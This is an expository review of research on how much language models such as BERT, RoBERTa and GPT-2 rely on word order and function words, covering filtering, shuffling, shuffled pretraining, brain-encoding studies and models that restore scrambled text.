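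*NLI Data Sanity Check* also treats a large drop as a sign of a good benchmark. On the first part of ANLI, an inference dataset written to fool a model, deleting the nouns lowered RoBERTa's accuracy from 73.8% to 43.7%. This suggests that ANLI has fewer shortcuts than MNLI, but it doesn't show that ANLI requires grammar, because any test about particular people and things should become harder without the nouns that name them. On the later parts of ANLI, deleting conjunctions, pronouns or determiners raised accuracy by 0.1 to 2.1 points. These gains may be noise, since each part has only 1,000 to 1,200 items.

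### Reading comprehension from half the words

Sugawara and colleagues applied filters to ten datasets of questions about short texts. They trained BERT on intact passages and filtered only the test passages, leaving the questions and answer options unchanged. On average, BERT kept 89.2% of its original score with content words only and 51.4% with function words only. They concluded that most of the questions BERT could already answer do not necessarily require grammatical reasoning.

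BERT could answer many of the questions without any passage, so the second figure may overstate how informative function words are. Sugawara and colleagues report BERT's score without the passage for the five multiple-choice datasets, which lets us calculate normalised drops for them.

| Dataset | Full passage | Content words | Function words | No passage | Normalised drop, content words only | Normalised drop, function words only |
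|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 52.7% | 48.0% | 44.0% | 40.3% | 0.38 | 0.70 |
| MCTest | 87.8% | 80.3% | 32.2% | 32.5% | 0.14 | 1.01 |
| MultiRC | 78.0% | 74.5% | 61.9% | 61.7% | 0.21 | 0.99 |
| RACE | 68.8% | 62.0% | 43.2% | 41.0% | 0.24 | 0.92 |
| SWAG | 85.4% | 82.6% | 68.9% | 71.7% | 0.20 | 1.20 |

Function words alone were almost useless on four of the five datasets. On ARC, the passage adds only 12.4 points, so the ratios there are less reliable. Content words also look less sufficient when the loss is measured against the passage's contribution. Across these five datasets, removing the function words lowered the original score by 7% on average, but lowered the passage's contribution by 24%.

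In MCTest, where passages average 248 tokens, the two filters remove almost exactly the same number of tokens, about 107. The number of missing words therefore doesn't explain why BERT scored 80.3% with the content words and 32.2% with the function words. The filters differ more in SQuAD v1.1, another of the ten datasets, where keeping only function words removes 77 tokens per passage and keeping only content words removes 51.

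Some of the loss occurred because the model had not been trained on filtered passages. On CoQA, a set of conversational questions scored by how well the model's answer overlaps with the right one, BERT scored 77.4 with intact passages and 60.9 with content words only. Training on filtered passages raised the second score to 71.0. Across the ten datasets, retraining raised the average from 89.2% to 92.5% of the original score, even though training failed to converge on RACE.

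The researchers also checked whether a person could answer the filtered questions. They drew 20 questions from SQuAD v1.1 and 20 from RACE, all answered correctly by BERT from the intact passages. They judged all 20 SQuAD questions and 19 of the RACE questions answerable from the content words alone. The sample is small and excludes questions that BERT got wrong, where grammar may matter more.

### Filters and brain responses

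Kauf and colleagues used filters for a different purpose. Language models represent a sentence internally as a long list of numbers, and these numbers can predict brain activity in someone reading the same sentence. The researchers wanted to know which properties of the sentence make this possible.

They used brain scans of ten people who had read 627 sentences. For each small region of the brain's language areas, they fitted a linear formula that predicts the region's response from GPT-2's representation of the sentence. They fitted the formulas on 80% of the sentences and tested them on the other 20%. In the main experiment, GPT-2 received altered versions of the test sentences, but the brain responses were to the originals. The score is the correlation between the predicted and measured responses. The last column below divides each loss by the difference between the scores for the intact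 sentence and for random words.

| Text given to GPT-2 | Score | Share of the gain lost |
|---|---|---|
| Intact sentence | .35 | 0 |
| One pair of neighbouring words swapped | .32 | 0.09 |
| Three, five or seven such swaps | .29 | 0.19 |
| Random order that separates related words | .28 | 0.22 |
| Reverse order | .27 | 0.25 |
| Content words only | .28 | 0.22 |
| Nouns only | .21 | 0.44 |
| Function words only | .06 | 0.91 |
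| The same number of nouns, chosen at random | .04 | 0.97 |
| Random words, same length as the sentence | .03 | 1 |

The random nouns control for length. They scored .04 and the sentence's own nouns scored .21, so the score depends on which nouns the sentence contains, not just how many. Function words alone did not score significantly higher than random nouns. The filters follow those of O'Connor and Andreas, who found that nouns alone also preserve most of the usable information in distant text.

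These results support the first half of the paper's title, that word meanings contribute most. They are weaker evidence about syntax because the measure may not be very sensitive to it. The sentences came from passages of three or four sentences on one subject, and the random split usually put sentences from the same passage in both the training and test sets. When Kauf and colleagues kept each passage together, the score for intact sentences fell from .35 to about .10. Much of the original score may therefore reflect the passage's subject, which a few nouns can identify in any order, or the similarity of brain activity at nearby moments.

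The researchers also fitted new formulas to GPT-2's representations of the altered text, and the pattern of results was similar. This makes it less likely that the original formulas failed only because they had been fitted to representations of normal text. But GPT-2 itself had learned only from normal text, so the filtered sentences were still unlike its training data.

In *Information-Restricted Neural Language Models Reveal Different Brain Regions' Sensitivity to Semantics, Syntax* (2023), Pasquiou, Lakretz and colleagues avoided this problem by training the language models on restricted text. They made two new versions of a large collection of novels. One kept only the content words. The other replaced every word and punctuation mark with a code for its part of speech, its grammatical form and the number of phrases that end there. They trained GPT-2 and GloVe, an older method that gives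 each word a fixed list of numbers, on both versions and on the original text.

They then checked what the restricted models had learned, a step that many filtering studies omit. They used simple classifiers to predict each word's grammatical code and category of meaning from the models' representations. For the models trained on codes, the classifiers got the grammar right more than 95% of the time and the meaning about 25% of the time, with chance at 16%. For the models trained on content words, they got the meaning right more than 80% of the time and the grammar 45% of the time, so the content-word filter had removed only part of the grammatical information. Pasquiou and colleagues suggest that one reason is that content words still carry features such as number, like the plural in "dogs".

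In 51 people listening to *The Little Prince*, both kinds of restricted model predicted brain activity in much the same wide network of regions. Word meanings contributed uniquely across most of that network, but grammatical codes did so in only a few areas. These results need not conflict with the near-zero score for function words in Kauf and colleagues' experiment, because a sentence's function words are not the same as its syntax. A function-word filter reduces the bike phrase to "the behind the", whereas its grammatical codes still show two phrases, each with a determiner, an adjective and a noun. The full grammatical pattern might therefore score higher than function words alone.

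In most of the brain, GPT-2 trained on the original novels predicted activity better than the two restricted versions combined. This may mean that meaning and grammar contribute more together than separately. Pasquiou and colleagues point out that their content-word filter removed some meaning along with the grammar, which could also explain the result. Without "and" and "or", a model cannot distinguish "A and B" from "A or B", and without pronouns, some verbs lose their subjects or objects.

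### Separating the filter from its side effects

Because most filters preserve word order, "blue bike red car" still suggests that the bike is blue and the car red. Pasquiou and colleagues partly dealt with this by preventing GPT-2 from using the absolute positions of content words, while keeping information about which words were near each other. A more general solution is to combine filtering with shuffling and compare four scores, as in this invented example:

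| | Original order | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| All words | 80% | 76% |
| Content words only | 77% | 60% |

Shuffling alone lowers the score by 4 points and filtering alone by 3, but doing both lowers it by 20. If the two effects were independent, the combined loss would be about 7 points. The larger loss means that word order had been making up for missing function words and vice versa, so the small individual losses don't show that either is unimportant. Neither Sugawara and colleagues nor Kauf and colleagues tested filtered text in shuffled order.

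The remaining words can also suggest who did what to whom because one reading is more plausible, as in "boy kicked ball". To control for this, the experimenter can use sentences in which the participants could plausibly swap roles. Kauf and colleagues give the example "The boy introduced the teacher to the girl" and expect structure to have a stronger effect on such sentences. For function words, they suggest pairs such as "The book is on the table" and "The book is under the table", which have the same content words and are equally plausible.

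Logical words need a separate test because some are function words and others, such as "not", may count as adverbs. Sugawara and colleagues deleted fifteen of them, including "not", "if" and "every", and BERT's scores fell by only 1.3% on average. But a SQuAD v1.1 passage contains only about two of these words, and they may not be near the answer. Reporting scores separately for questions whose answers depend on a logical word would be more informative. To test grammar without changing the logic, an experimenter can also keep "not", "and", "or" and "if" in the filtered text.

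A model may be able to guess the deleted words. Talman and colleagues hid one noun in each sentence of MRPC, the paraphrase task, and asked RoBERTa to predict it. It got the exact noun right 34.1% of the time when the rest of the sentence was intact and 14.7% of the time when all the other nouns were missing too. For verbs, the figures were 66.4% and 31.1%. A small drop in performance after deleting the verbs may therefore mean that the model doesn't need them or that it can partly reconstruct them. Measuring how often the model guesses the missing words shows how serious this problem is.

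They also looked for other words that could reveal the answer. After they deleted all the nouns from the film reviews in SST-2, RoBERTa still classified 761 sentences correctly. A dictionary of positive and negative words classified only 383 of these correctly. After they deleted the adjectives as well, RoBERTa classified 672 sentences correctly, of which the dictionary got 125 right. The remaining cues must often be subtler than obviously positive or negative words, or at least missing from the dictionary.

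Finally, taggers make mistakes, and some words are hard even for people to classify. In one of the SST-2 examples, the adjective filter removed "compelling" and "intense" from a review of an "intense, brooding character study" but left "brooding", which describes the film just as "intense" does. Such errors matter only when they change whether the filter keeps a word. Confusing a noun with an adjective changes the result of a nouns-only filter, but not of one that keeps both. Experimenters can count the words wrongly kept or removed by checking a sample by hand or repeating the test on text that people have tagged.

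## Why accuracy can stay high: redundant word order and incomplete shuffles

When shuffling hardly lowers a model's score, there are at least four possible explanations, and each predicts something that an experimenter can check.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The model ignores structure | It treats "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" alike, even when the right answers differ |
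| The words settle the answer, so their order is redundant | People or a structure-blind baseline do well with the words alone, and the losses come mainly from items whose words fit two answers |
| The shuffle left order behind | The score falls further under a more thorough shuffle |
| The model restores the original order and answers from that | It can write out the original sentence, and it answers correctly when intact sentences differ only in who did what |

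Several of these explanations can be true at once. If a model learns from text in which word order is mostly redundant, training puts little pressure on it to use order. Redundancy and restoration are the hardest to tell apart, because both predict high scores on sentences whose words suggest a single order. If a structure-blind baseline matches the ordinary model's score on shuffled text, the model doesn't need to restore the order to reach that score. Large models can restore a good deal of scrambled text, but only when the words or the surviving fragments indicate the right order.

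### How often the words reveal who did what

Mahowald, Diachek and colleagues (2022), in *Experimentally measuring the redundancy of grammatical cues in transitive clauses*, measured how often people can work out who did what from the words alone. They took clauses with a subject, a verb and an object from ordinary text, kept only the main word of each part, and removed any endings that would give the roles away. Participants saw the verb and then the two nouns in random order, as in "chewed bone dog", and chose the noun that does the action, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. Average accuracy was between 88.0% and 89.7% in four English experiments, and 86.7% in Russian, which marks roles mainly with endings.

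People did best when the subject was animate and the object was not, as in "guys cooked food", and worst in the reverse case, as in "shops have owners". Clauses with two animate nouns, such as "Petrarch meets Laura", were also difficult, since either person could have met the other.

Mahowald and colleagues conclude that grammar is necessary in at most 10–15% of such clauses. That limit is too low if people sometimes guess, because half of their guesses will be right. Suppose people can tell the answer from the words in 78% of clauses and guess in the other 22%. They will score 78 + 11 = 89%. If all the errors instead come from clauses whose words point to the wrong noun, such as "the bone chewed the dog", only 11% of clauses need grammar. The true share for these English clauses is probably between 11% and 22%. People scored 80% or less on 15–21% of the clauses, depending on the experiment.

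These figures cover only the minority of clauses that have two full nouns. About 85% of the English clauses in the original sample contained a pronoun, and forms such as "I" and "them" show whether they are subject or object. With pronouns included, Mahowald and colleagues estimate that word order is redundant in about 95% of English transitive clauses and 98% of Russian ones with their endings intact. Both estimates still count lucky guesses as redundancy.

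They also trained small neural networks to pick out the subject in 30 languages, using lists of numbers that represent the meanings of the three words. The median accuracy was 87%, and individual results ranged from 65% for a Chinese collection to 99% for a Hungarian one. The networks received the words with their endings, so accuracy was higher for languages that mark roles on nouns (an average of 89%, against 82% for the others).

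However, whether word order is redundant depends on the question. Feldman and colleagues found that words that reveal a text's topic may not be enough to identify a missing word.

### Searching for the likeliest order

Whitammer, Lanka and colleagues (2021), in *Studying word order through iterative shuffling*, tried to recover the order of whole sentences. (Other papers cite this work under the name Malkin.) Their algorithm, IBIS, takes a bag of words and searches for the order to which a language model gives the highest probability. Trying every order is impossible for all but the shortest sentences, so IBIS improves a random order step by step:

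1. It considers ways of cutting the current order into a few pieces and rearranging them. Cutting "chased a cat the dog" before "the" and swapping the two pieces gives "the dog chased a cat".
2. It estimates how much each rearrangement would help. The language model has already calculated how probable every word is after each point in the current order, and IBIS uses these probabilities as approximate costs for placing one word after another.
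3. It selects 128 promising rearrangements and has the language model score each one in full. This check is necessary because moving a piece also changes the context of the words after it.
4. It keeps the best of them if it is more probable than the current order, and repeats the process until 128 rounds in a row bring no improvement.

With GPT-2 as the language model, IBIS scored 50.0 BLEU on news sentences averaging 23 words, compared with 47.1 for the best earlier method. BLEU measures how many short word sequences two texts share, and identical texts score 100. GPT-2 gave the recovered sentences a slightly higher average probability than the originals, so for many of the remaining errors, the most probable order differs from the writer's, and a better search would not fix them.

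Short sentences were much easier to recover. For Wikipedia sentences without punctuation, BLEU was 77.4 for five to nine words and 31.4 for 40 to 49 words. Three people compared 250 recovered sentences with the originals and rated more than half of the pairs below 20 words as similar or identical in meaning. This result is weaker than the paper's claim that words "can rarely be permuted" into a phrase with substantially different information, since the meaning of many short sentences may have changed. In one failure, an essay by Mao that furthered the thesis of Marx and Lenin became an essay by Marx and Lenin that furthered Mao's thesis.

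With more context, the order of a few words was easy to infer. Whitammer and colleagues tested GPT-2 on 43 tokens of ordered text followed by seven in unknown order. The true order was the most probable of all 5,040 possibilities 83% of the time. GPT-2 predicted the next token correctly 38.1% of the time when the order was known, 36.3% when its predictions were weighted by the probability of each order, and 14.3% when all orders were treated as equally likely. The test text came from a reconstruction of GPT-2's training data, so memorised passages may have raised the 83% and 36.3% figures.

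The most useful experiment for interpreting shuffling tests evaluated BERT, fine-tuned on normal text, on three versions of the GLUE test items.

| Task | Original order | Random order | Order found by IBIS | Share of the drop recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 83.7% | 65.5% | 79.4% | 76% |
| QNLI | 90.7% | 74.8% | 86.4% | 73% |
| QQP | 87.3% | 72.3% | 84.4% | 81% |
| MRPC | 83.6% | 73.1% | 81.0% | 75% |
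| RTE | 64.8% | 56.5% | 64.8% | 100% |
| SST-2 | 91.9% | 80.7% | 86.0% | 47% |

IBIS received only the bag of words, so everything it recovered must have come from the words and from GPT-2's knowledge of English. On most of these tasks, about three-quarters of the drop from shuffling therefore did not reflect missing information. BERT needed the words in an order it could process, which another system could supply. Whitammer and colleagues conclude that the models need word order although the order itself carries little information.

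They also state that bags of words explain at least 95% of the accuracy on inference tasks such as MNLI. That figure is 79.4 divided by 83.7, so it includes accuracy that guessing alone would achieve. Counting only accuracy above the 33.3% expected from guessing among three labels, the share is 91%. On SST-2, where chance is 50%, the same adjustment lowers the share from 94% to 86%.

### Measuring redundancy sentence by sentence

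If redundancy explains small drops in accuracy, shuffling should change a model's answers less often when a sentence's original order is easy to recover. Chen, O'Donnell and Reddy (2024) tested this prediction in *When does word order matter and when doesn't it?* They trained T5, a language model that turns one text into another, to restore the order of 100,000 Wikipedia sentences, each shuffled in six ways. When tested on artificial sentences, the trained model restored 94.8% of those like "Sam throws the rock", where only one noun can do the throwing, but 50.6% of those like "Sam beats John", where either name could be the subject.

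To measure redundancy, they estimated the pointwise mutual information between each sentence and its shuffled version:

pointwise mutual information = log₂ [probability of the sentence given its shuffled words / probability of the sentence]

The reordering model supplies the top probability and an ordinary language model supplies the bottom one. A high value means that the shuffled words make the original sentence much easier to predict. This can happen whether or not order is redundant, though Chen, O'Donnell and Reddy treat a high value as a sign of redundancy. Suppose "Sam beats John" and "John beats Sam" each have a probability of one in a million, and no other order of these words is possible, so order decides the meaning. Given the words, each sentence has a probability of 0.5, so the mutual information is log₂(500,000), or about 18.9 bits. Now suppose "Sam throws the rock" has a probability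 of two in a million and is the only possible order of its words, so order adds nothing. Its probability given the words is 1, and the mutual information is again about 18.9 bits.

With exact probabilities, this measure depends only on how unusual the bag of words is. The negative logarithm of the top probability alone would better measure what word order adds. It gives one bit for "Sam beats John" and zero for "Sam throws the rock".

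The study's estimates may still track redundancy to some extent, because the reordering model's failures lowered the values. Some values were negative, which is impossible with exact probabilities. One negative value came from a question about how India would be affected if Donald Trump became president of the US. The model reordered it into a question about how the US would be affected if he became president of India.

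They compared these values with RoBERTa's answers on seven tasks, using only items it had answered correctly in the original order. Items with higher values were more likely to keep their correct answers after shuffling, but the interval for the effect size was −0.09 to 3.67, which includes zero. The relationship also varied by task. It was almost flat for SST-2, which uses film reviews, and steep for BoolQ, which asks yes/no questions about a passage. The prediction is plausible, but these results are modest evidence for it.

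### How an average hides the items that need order

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items with two possible answers each. The words alone determine the answer to 900 of them, while only word order determines the answer to the other 100.

| | 900 items settled by words | 100 items settled by order | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that uses order | 95% | 95% | 95.0% |
| Model that ignores order | 95% | 50% | 90.5% |

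The second model can only guess on the items that need order, but its overall score is just 4.5 points lower. If a model given no text scores 50%, the normalised drop is also small for the whole benchmark (4.5/45, or 0.10), although it is 45/45, or 1, for the 100 items that need order. A model that ignores order completely should therefore show only a small average drop if few items require order.

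A high average can also hide that a model does use word order when it matters. Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022), in *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order*, trained small classifiers on the internal representations of BERT and GPT-2 to tell subjects from objects. Most nouns had the role that the word alone suggests, and the classifiers did well on these at every layer. For nouns in unexpected roles, such as the onion in "the onion chopped the chef", they did badly in the early layers and well in the later ones. Average accuracy over all nouns was high at every layer, which hid this improvement.

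They then swapped the subject and object in real sentences. In the later layers, the classifiers could usually identify the new roles, even though the words were the same. They also trained new classifiers on sentences scrambled so that no word moved more than two places. Accuracy for nouns in unexpected roles was then close to chance, so a word's approximate position was not enough to identify its role. These models represent roles that only word order reveals, which counts against the idea that they ignore structure altogether. The experiments don't show whether the models rely on those representations in a task like MNLI.

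### Pretraining on shuffled sentences

The models in all these tests were first trained on ordinary text, a stage called pretraining. In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) shuffled the pretraining text too. They trained versions of RoBERTa from scratch to predict hidden words in 16 gigabytes of books and Wikipedia articles. For the main version, they shuffled each sentence once so that no word kept its place. For others, they shuffled groups of two, three or four words, keeping the order within each group.

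They also trained a version on intact text without position embeddings, the lists of numbers that give RoBERTa each token's position. RoBERTa receives all tokens at once, so it cannot detect their order without these embeddings. (A model that reads from left to right can still infer positions from the number of earlier tokens, according to *Language Model Behavior* (2023).) They then trained each version further on the individual tasks, with the words in normal order.

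The last column of the table is the loss from shuffled pretraining divided by the gap between the normal model and the one without positions. PAWS is a paraphrase task whose sentence pairs share most of their words, often in a different order.

| Task | Normal pretraining | Shuffled words | Shuffled groups of four | No positions | Share of the gap lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QNLI | 92.5% | 89.1% | 91.7% | 77.6% | 0.23 |
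| RTE | 73.6% | 68.5% | 70.9% | 54.8% | 0.27 |
| QQP | 91.3% | 91.0% | 91.4% | 87.8% | 0.07 |
| SST-2 | 93.8% | 90.4% | 92.5% | 83.2% | 0.32 |
| MRPC | 89.1% | 86.1% | 86.9% | 72.8% | 0.19 |
| MNLI | 86.1% | 82.6% | 83.8% | 63.4% | 0.15 |
| PAWS | 94.5% | 89.7% | 94.3% | 57.2% | 0.13 |

Pretraining on shuffled text lowered scores by 3.3 points on average. In the first version of the paper, Sinha and colleagues attributed the success of these models "almost entirely" to statistics about which words occur together, but they changed this to "mostly" in the published version.

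Without positions, RoBERTa scored 57.2% on PAWS, about the same as a model with no pretraining (56.6%). The model with shuffled pretraining scored 89.7%, so it must have been using word order, which it could have learned from the ordered text of the task itself. Sinha and colleagues tested this by shuffling the task's training text as well. Accuracy on normal test items then fell noticeably on every task except QQP and QNLI. The small losses in the table therefore show that a model can do without normal order in pretraining if it can learn about order later.

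Tests without further training showed a much larger gap between the models. In one, the model had to choose between the singular and plural forms of the verb in sentences such as "the keys to the cabinet are on the table". The normally pretrained model chose correctly 91.2% of the time and the model pretrained on shuffled text 59.0%, where chance is 50%. The shuffled model had learned little about this part of English grammar, even though its GLUE scores were only slightly lower.

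### The order that survived

In *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, Abdou, Ravishankar and colleagues (2022) argued that the shuffled pretraining text kept traces of its original order. Sinha and colleagues had shuffled the words before splitting them into subwords. If "umbrella" was split into "umb" and "rella", "umb" still came directly before "rella" wherever the word appeared, and the model could learn from such pairs that neighbouring positions belong together. Shuffling after the split would have scattered the pieces.

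Some pairs of whole words also stayed together by chance, especially in short sentences. On average, a uniform shuffle keeps 20% of the neighbouring pairs in a five-word sentence and 5% in a twenty-word one. The rule that every word must change position can raise this share. Under that rule, "dog bites man" can only become "bites man dog" or "man dog bites", and each keeps one of the two original pairs.

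Sentence length leaks information too, even when the experimenter shuffles subwords. A token in position 40 must come from a sentence of at least 40 tokens, and long sentences tend to use different words from short ones. A model can therefore learn which words are typical of late positions. Abdou and colleagues checked this with small models trained on random words. The position embeddings showed no meaningful pattern when all the words came from one distribution, but a pattern appeared when short and long sentences used different distributions. Capital letters and punctuation can also reveal positions, so Mayer Martins and colleagues removed both before shuffling.

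To find out whether the full-sized models had kept information about order, Abdou and colleagues gave them intact sentences and trained a simple classifier to predict which of two words came first. With 2,000 training examples, the classifier was right 81.5% of the time for the normal model, 66.0% for the shuffled one and 50.4% for the one without positions. They took this as evidence that shuffled models learn about natural word order. But the intact sentences came with correct position embeddings, which a model might pass along without having learned anything about English. Testing an untrained model with position embeddings would show whether this explains the result, but they do not report such a test.

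Two studies show how much leftover order can help at test time. In *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026), language models tried to restore scrambled expressions. For expressions they could explain well in normal order, they succeeded 18.4% of the time when no neighbouring pair was intact, 28.8% with one intact pair and 40.2% with two. In the 2026 experiments on written-out reasoning, shuffling whole words left most of the accuracy on competition mathematics intact, but when Chen and colleagues shuffled tokens instead, OLMo-3.1-32B solved only 1.3% of the problems. Unfamiliar input may account for part of that drop, but order inside words clearly matters a lot.

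### Tasks that needed order, and what remains of the claim

Abdou and colleagues also tested the same pretrained models on harder tasks, again after further training on normal text. The scores in the table are accuracies unless marked F1, which combines the share of the right answers that a model finds with the share of its answers that are right.

| Task | Normal pretraining | Shuffled words | No positions | Drop | Share of the gap lost |
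|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd schemas (whom does a pronoun refer to?) | 73.5 | 62.9 | 63.1 | 10.6 | 1.02 |
| WinoGrande (a larger set of the same kind) | 62.9 | 55.7 | 52.7 | 7.2 | 0.71 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions on a passage) | 77.6 | 72.4 | 66.0 | 5.2 | 0.45 |
| WiC (does a word have the same sense twice?) | 67.4 | 63.0 | 55.4 | 4.4 | 0.37 |
| CommitmentBank (is the writer committed to a claim?), F1 | 88.2 | 79.7 | 63.5 | 8.5 | 0.34 |
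| COPA (which cause or effect is likelier?) | 61.6 | 59.7 | 55.6 | 1.9 | 0.32 |
| ReCoRD (fill a gap using a news story), F1 | 73.5 | 61.1 | 23.8 | 12.4 | 0.25 |
| MultiRC (questions on several sentences), F1 | 67.8 | 66.2 | 52.8 | 1.6 | 0.11 |

Abdou and colleagues group COPA and MultiRC as tasks with minimal losses, averaging 1.75 points compared with 8.1 for the other six. The tasks compare somewhat differently in the last column, which shows the loss as a share of the normal model's advantage over the one without positions. COPA loses few points, but that advantage was only six points, and almost a third of it disappears. ReCoRD loses the most points but a smaller share of its advantage.

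The effect of shuffling is clearest on the Winograd schemas, where a model pretrained on shuffled text did no better than one without position information. In "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him," either pronoun could refer to either man, so a reader has to know who did the explaining. Further training on ordered sentences did not make up for what the model had missed in pretraining.

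Normal word order in pretraining still adds little to GLUE scores, but it is unknown how much of the shuffled model's success came from the order that survived shuffling. Abdou and colleagues shuffled subwords only for small models, which they did not test on these tasks. Sinha and colleagues also shuffled words across the model's whole input window instead of within sentences, which leaves far fewer neighbours together by accident. That model did worse than the one trained on shuffled sentences but much better than the one without positions. Accidental pairs of words therefore cannot account for most of the result, though the order of subwords still might.

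There is less evidence that the shuffled model learned syntax. Sinha and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier to recover which words depend on which in news sentences. It found 66.5% of these links from the normal model's representations and 57.2% from the shuffled model's. But it also found 57.3% from a model pretrained on words drawn at random, which contain no syntax to learn. The classifier must therefore have found many links from the words it was given, without relying on syntax learned in pretraining.

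Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, retested the shuffled model with a more restricted method. It applies a single linear transformation to the words' representations, then connects the closest words using only the distances between them. This recovered 81.5% of the links for BERT but at most 9.3% for the shuffled RoBERTa, which is no better than chance, since a random tree over a 23-word sentence would get 2/23 of the links right, or about 9%.

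This low score is surprising, since the words alone give some clues about which of them belong together. The method may miss information that the earlier classifier could use. Vigneaux and colleagues also compare the shuffled model with BERT, not with a RoBERTa trained the same way on normal text, so some of the difference may have causes other than shuffling. Even so, their result agrees with the verb test. The shuffled model's high GLUE scores are poor evidence that it learned English syntax from shuffled sentences.

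## Language models that can repair or read through scrambled text

When IBIS put the words of shuffled GLUE sentences back in order, BERT regained most of its lost accuracy. A large language model may be able to infer the original sentence itself and then answer from it. Shuffling would then hardly lower its score, which is also the result expected from a model that ignores word order. But the model that infers the original sentence still depends on structure, because it restores the word order before answering.

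For a model that can repair or read through scrambled text, a small drop in score still shows that the benchmark doesn't require the words to be in order. It doesn't show whether the model uses structure after working out the order. Given "bites man dog", one model might restore "dog bites man" and use the grammar to decide who got bitten, while another might rely on what dogs and men usually do.

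Sometimes a model's output shows the repair. In *Unnatural Error Correction*, Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 a maths problem about two machines that make yo-yos, with the letters of each word scrambled. GPT-4 first wrote out the question correctly, then solved it. When a model gives only an answer, the experimenter has to test separately whether it repaired the text.

### Comparing restorations with answers

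In one test, a model must restore each scrambled text and, in a separate request, answer a question about it. The totals alone can mislead. Two models could each restore 60 of 100 passages and answer 80 of the 100 questions correctly, yet differ in how many questions they answer correctly about passages they failed to restore.

| | Right answers, 60 restored passages | Right answers, 40 other passages | Total |
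|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Model B | 40 | 40 | 80 |

Researchers need to compare restoration and accuracy item by item to see whether a model's answers depend on restoring the scrambled text. Model A is always right about passages it can restore and right half the time about the others, as expected if its answers depend on restoration. Model B does better on the passages it can't restore, so many of its answers must have another source.

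Model A's pattern still isn't proof, because short passages may be easier both to restore and to answer questions about. The experimenter should compare passages of similar length, using only questions that the model answers correctly from the intact text. A failed restoration is also hard to interpret, because a model may recover enough of the word order to answer a question without recovering all of it.

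Mehrafarin, Eshghi and Konstas (2024), in *Reasoning or a Semblance of it?*, tested whether LLaMA 2 and Flan-T5 could answer questions using scrambled text and whether they could unscramble it. They gave the models multiple-choice science questions from the QASC dataset, each with two facts that together lead to the answer. Shuffling the words of the facts hardly changed accuracy. But when asked to restore the original facts, LLaMA 2 succeeded only 10% of the time and Flan-T5 21%, mostly on short sentences.

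The comparison uses totals, but the gap is large enough to be informative. The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 scored 90% with the facts and 55% without them. If it could use only the facts it was able to restore, shuffling would have lowered its score by most of those 35 points. It more likely got its answers from the words themselves. Deleting the words that the facts share with the answer lowered its accuracy by 15 points.

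Results from the same year suggest that such tolerance depends on the task. *Is word order considered by foundation models?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested ChatGPT, Claude and LLaMA models on four tasks and found that word order mattered more for reasoning than for world knowledge. A companion paper, *Word Order's Impacts* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2024), tested gpt-3.5-turbo on both restoring scrambled text and responding to it. Scrambling lowered its score by 0.1% on computer science questions and by 35% on questions such as whether Richard Nixon was born before John F. Kennedy. Swapping the two names gives an equally good question with the opposite answer, so the scrambled words alone don't determine which question was the original.

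### Scrambled letters

Cao and colleagues also used paired requests, but they scrambled the letters within words and left the words in order. Their passages came from news published between March and August 2023, which the models were unlikely to have memorised. They measured restoration by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. When they scrambled all the letters of each word, GPT-4 removed more than 95% of the edit distance between the scrambled text and the original. GPT-3.5-turbo, given three examples, removed about 73%.

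To measure how well models answer questions about a scrambled passage, Cao and colleagues calculated how much of the accuracy gained from having the passage remained after scrambling. Their baseline was a passage whose letters had been replaced with random ones. GPT-4 kept 87.8% of the gain, a normalised drop of about 0.12. On a set of five-option maths problems, scrambling the question lowered GPT-4's accuracy only from 66.9% to 64.2%, while GPT-3.5-turbo fell from 52.8% to 29.9%. GPT-4 was therefore the best model at both restoring scrambled text and answering from it, although Cao and colleagues did not compare the two abilities item by item.

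These results provide little evidence about syntax. "Odg tbsei anm" still has the dog before the verb and the man after it, so a model that recognises the words can recover the sentence. A word's letters, in any order, are also nearly enough to identify it. Sperduti (2025), in *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, found that relatively few English words become indistinguishable when their inner letters are scrambled. "Form" and "from" do, but BERT can usually use the context to tell such words apart.

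In *Word Form Matters*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025) found signs of this repair inside Llama 3.2 and 3.3 models. They compared a model's internal representation of a scrambled word, such as "relatinioshp", with that of the correct word. The two became more alike from layer to layer. After light scrambling they were almost identical by the last layer, but after complete scrambling of the inner letters the similarity reached only about 0.5 out of 1. Hiding the rest of the sentence made hardly any difference. A model can't repair word order this way, because the clues to a sentence's order lie in how its words fit together.

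### Fluent but wrong restorations

Restoring word order is much harder, at least for small models. In *Language Re-generation*, Mohammadi, Frank and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 models that had learned from text in altered word orders to turn such text back into English. A model exactly restored 23% of fully shuffled spoken sentences, which averaged about 12 words.

The model recovered more grammar than this figure suggests. Mohammadi and colleagues used a parser to list which words depend on which in the original and restored sentences. The overlap with the original, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.18 for the shuffled text to 0.51 for the model's output. They argue that text is harder to restore when related words have moved further apart. But the model exactly restored 17% of sentences shuffled within three-word windows, a lower rate than for fully shuffled sentences.

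The model almost never recovered the original from fully shuffled book sentences, which averaged 47 words. It still produced fluent English, with related words about as close together as usual. A model that repairs text may therefore base its answer on a well-formed sentence with the wrong meaning, and readers could not detect the error from the sentence's fluency.

Exact matching can also hide partial success in much larger models. *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (2025) tested GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5 on putting historical events in order. On longer lists, the models got the order exactly right much less often, but their orders still correlated strongly with the true ones.

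### OrderProbe

A shuffled sentence often has several acceptable orders, which makes restorations hard to score. The OrderProbe benchmark, introduced in *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?*, mostly avoids this problem by using 3,543 fixed four-character expressions in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Dictionaries list such expressions in one conventional order. An example is the Chinese for "draw snake add feet", which means to spoil something with a needless addition.

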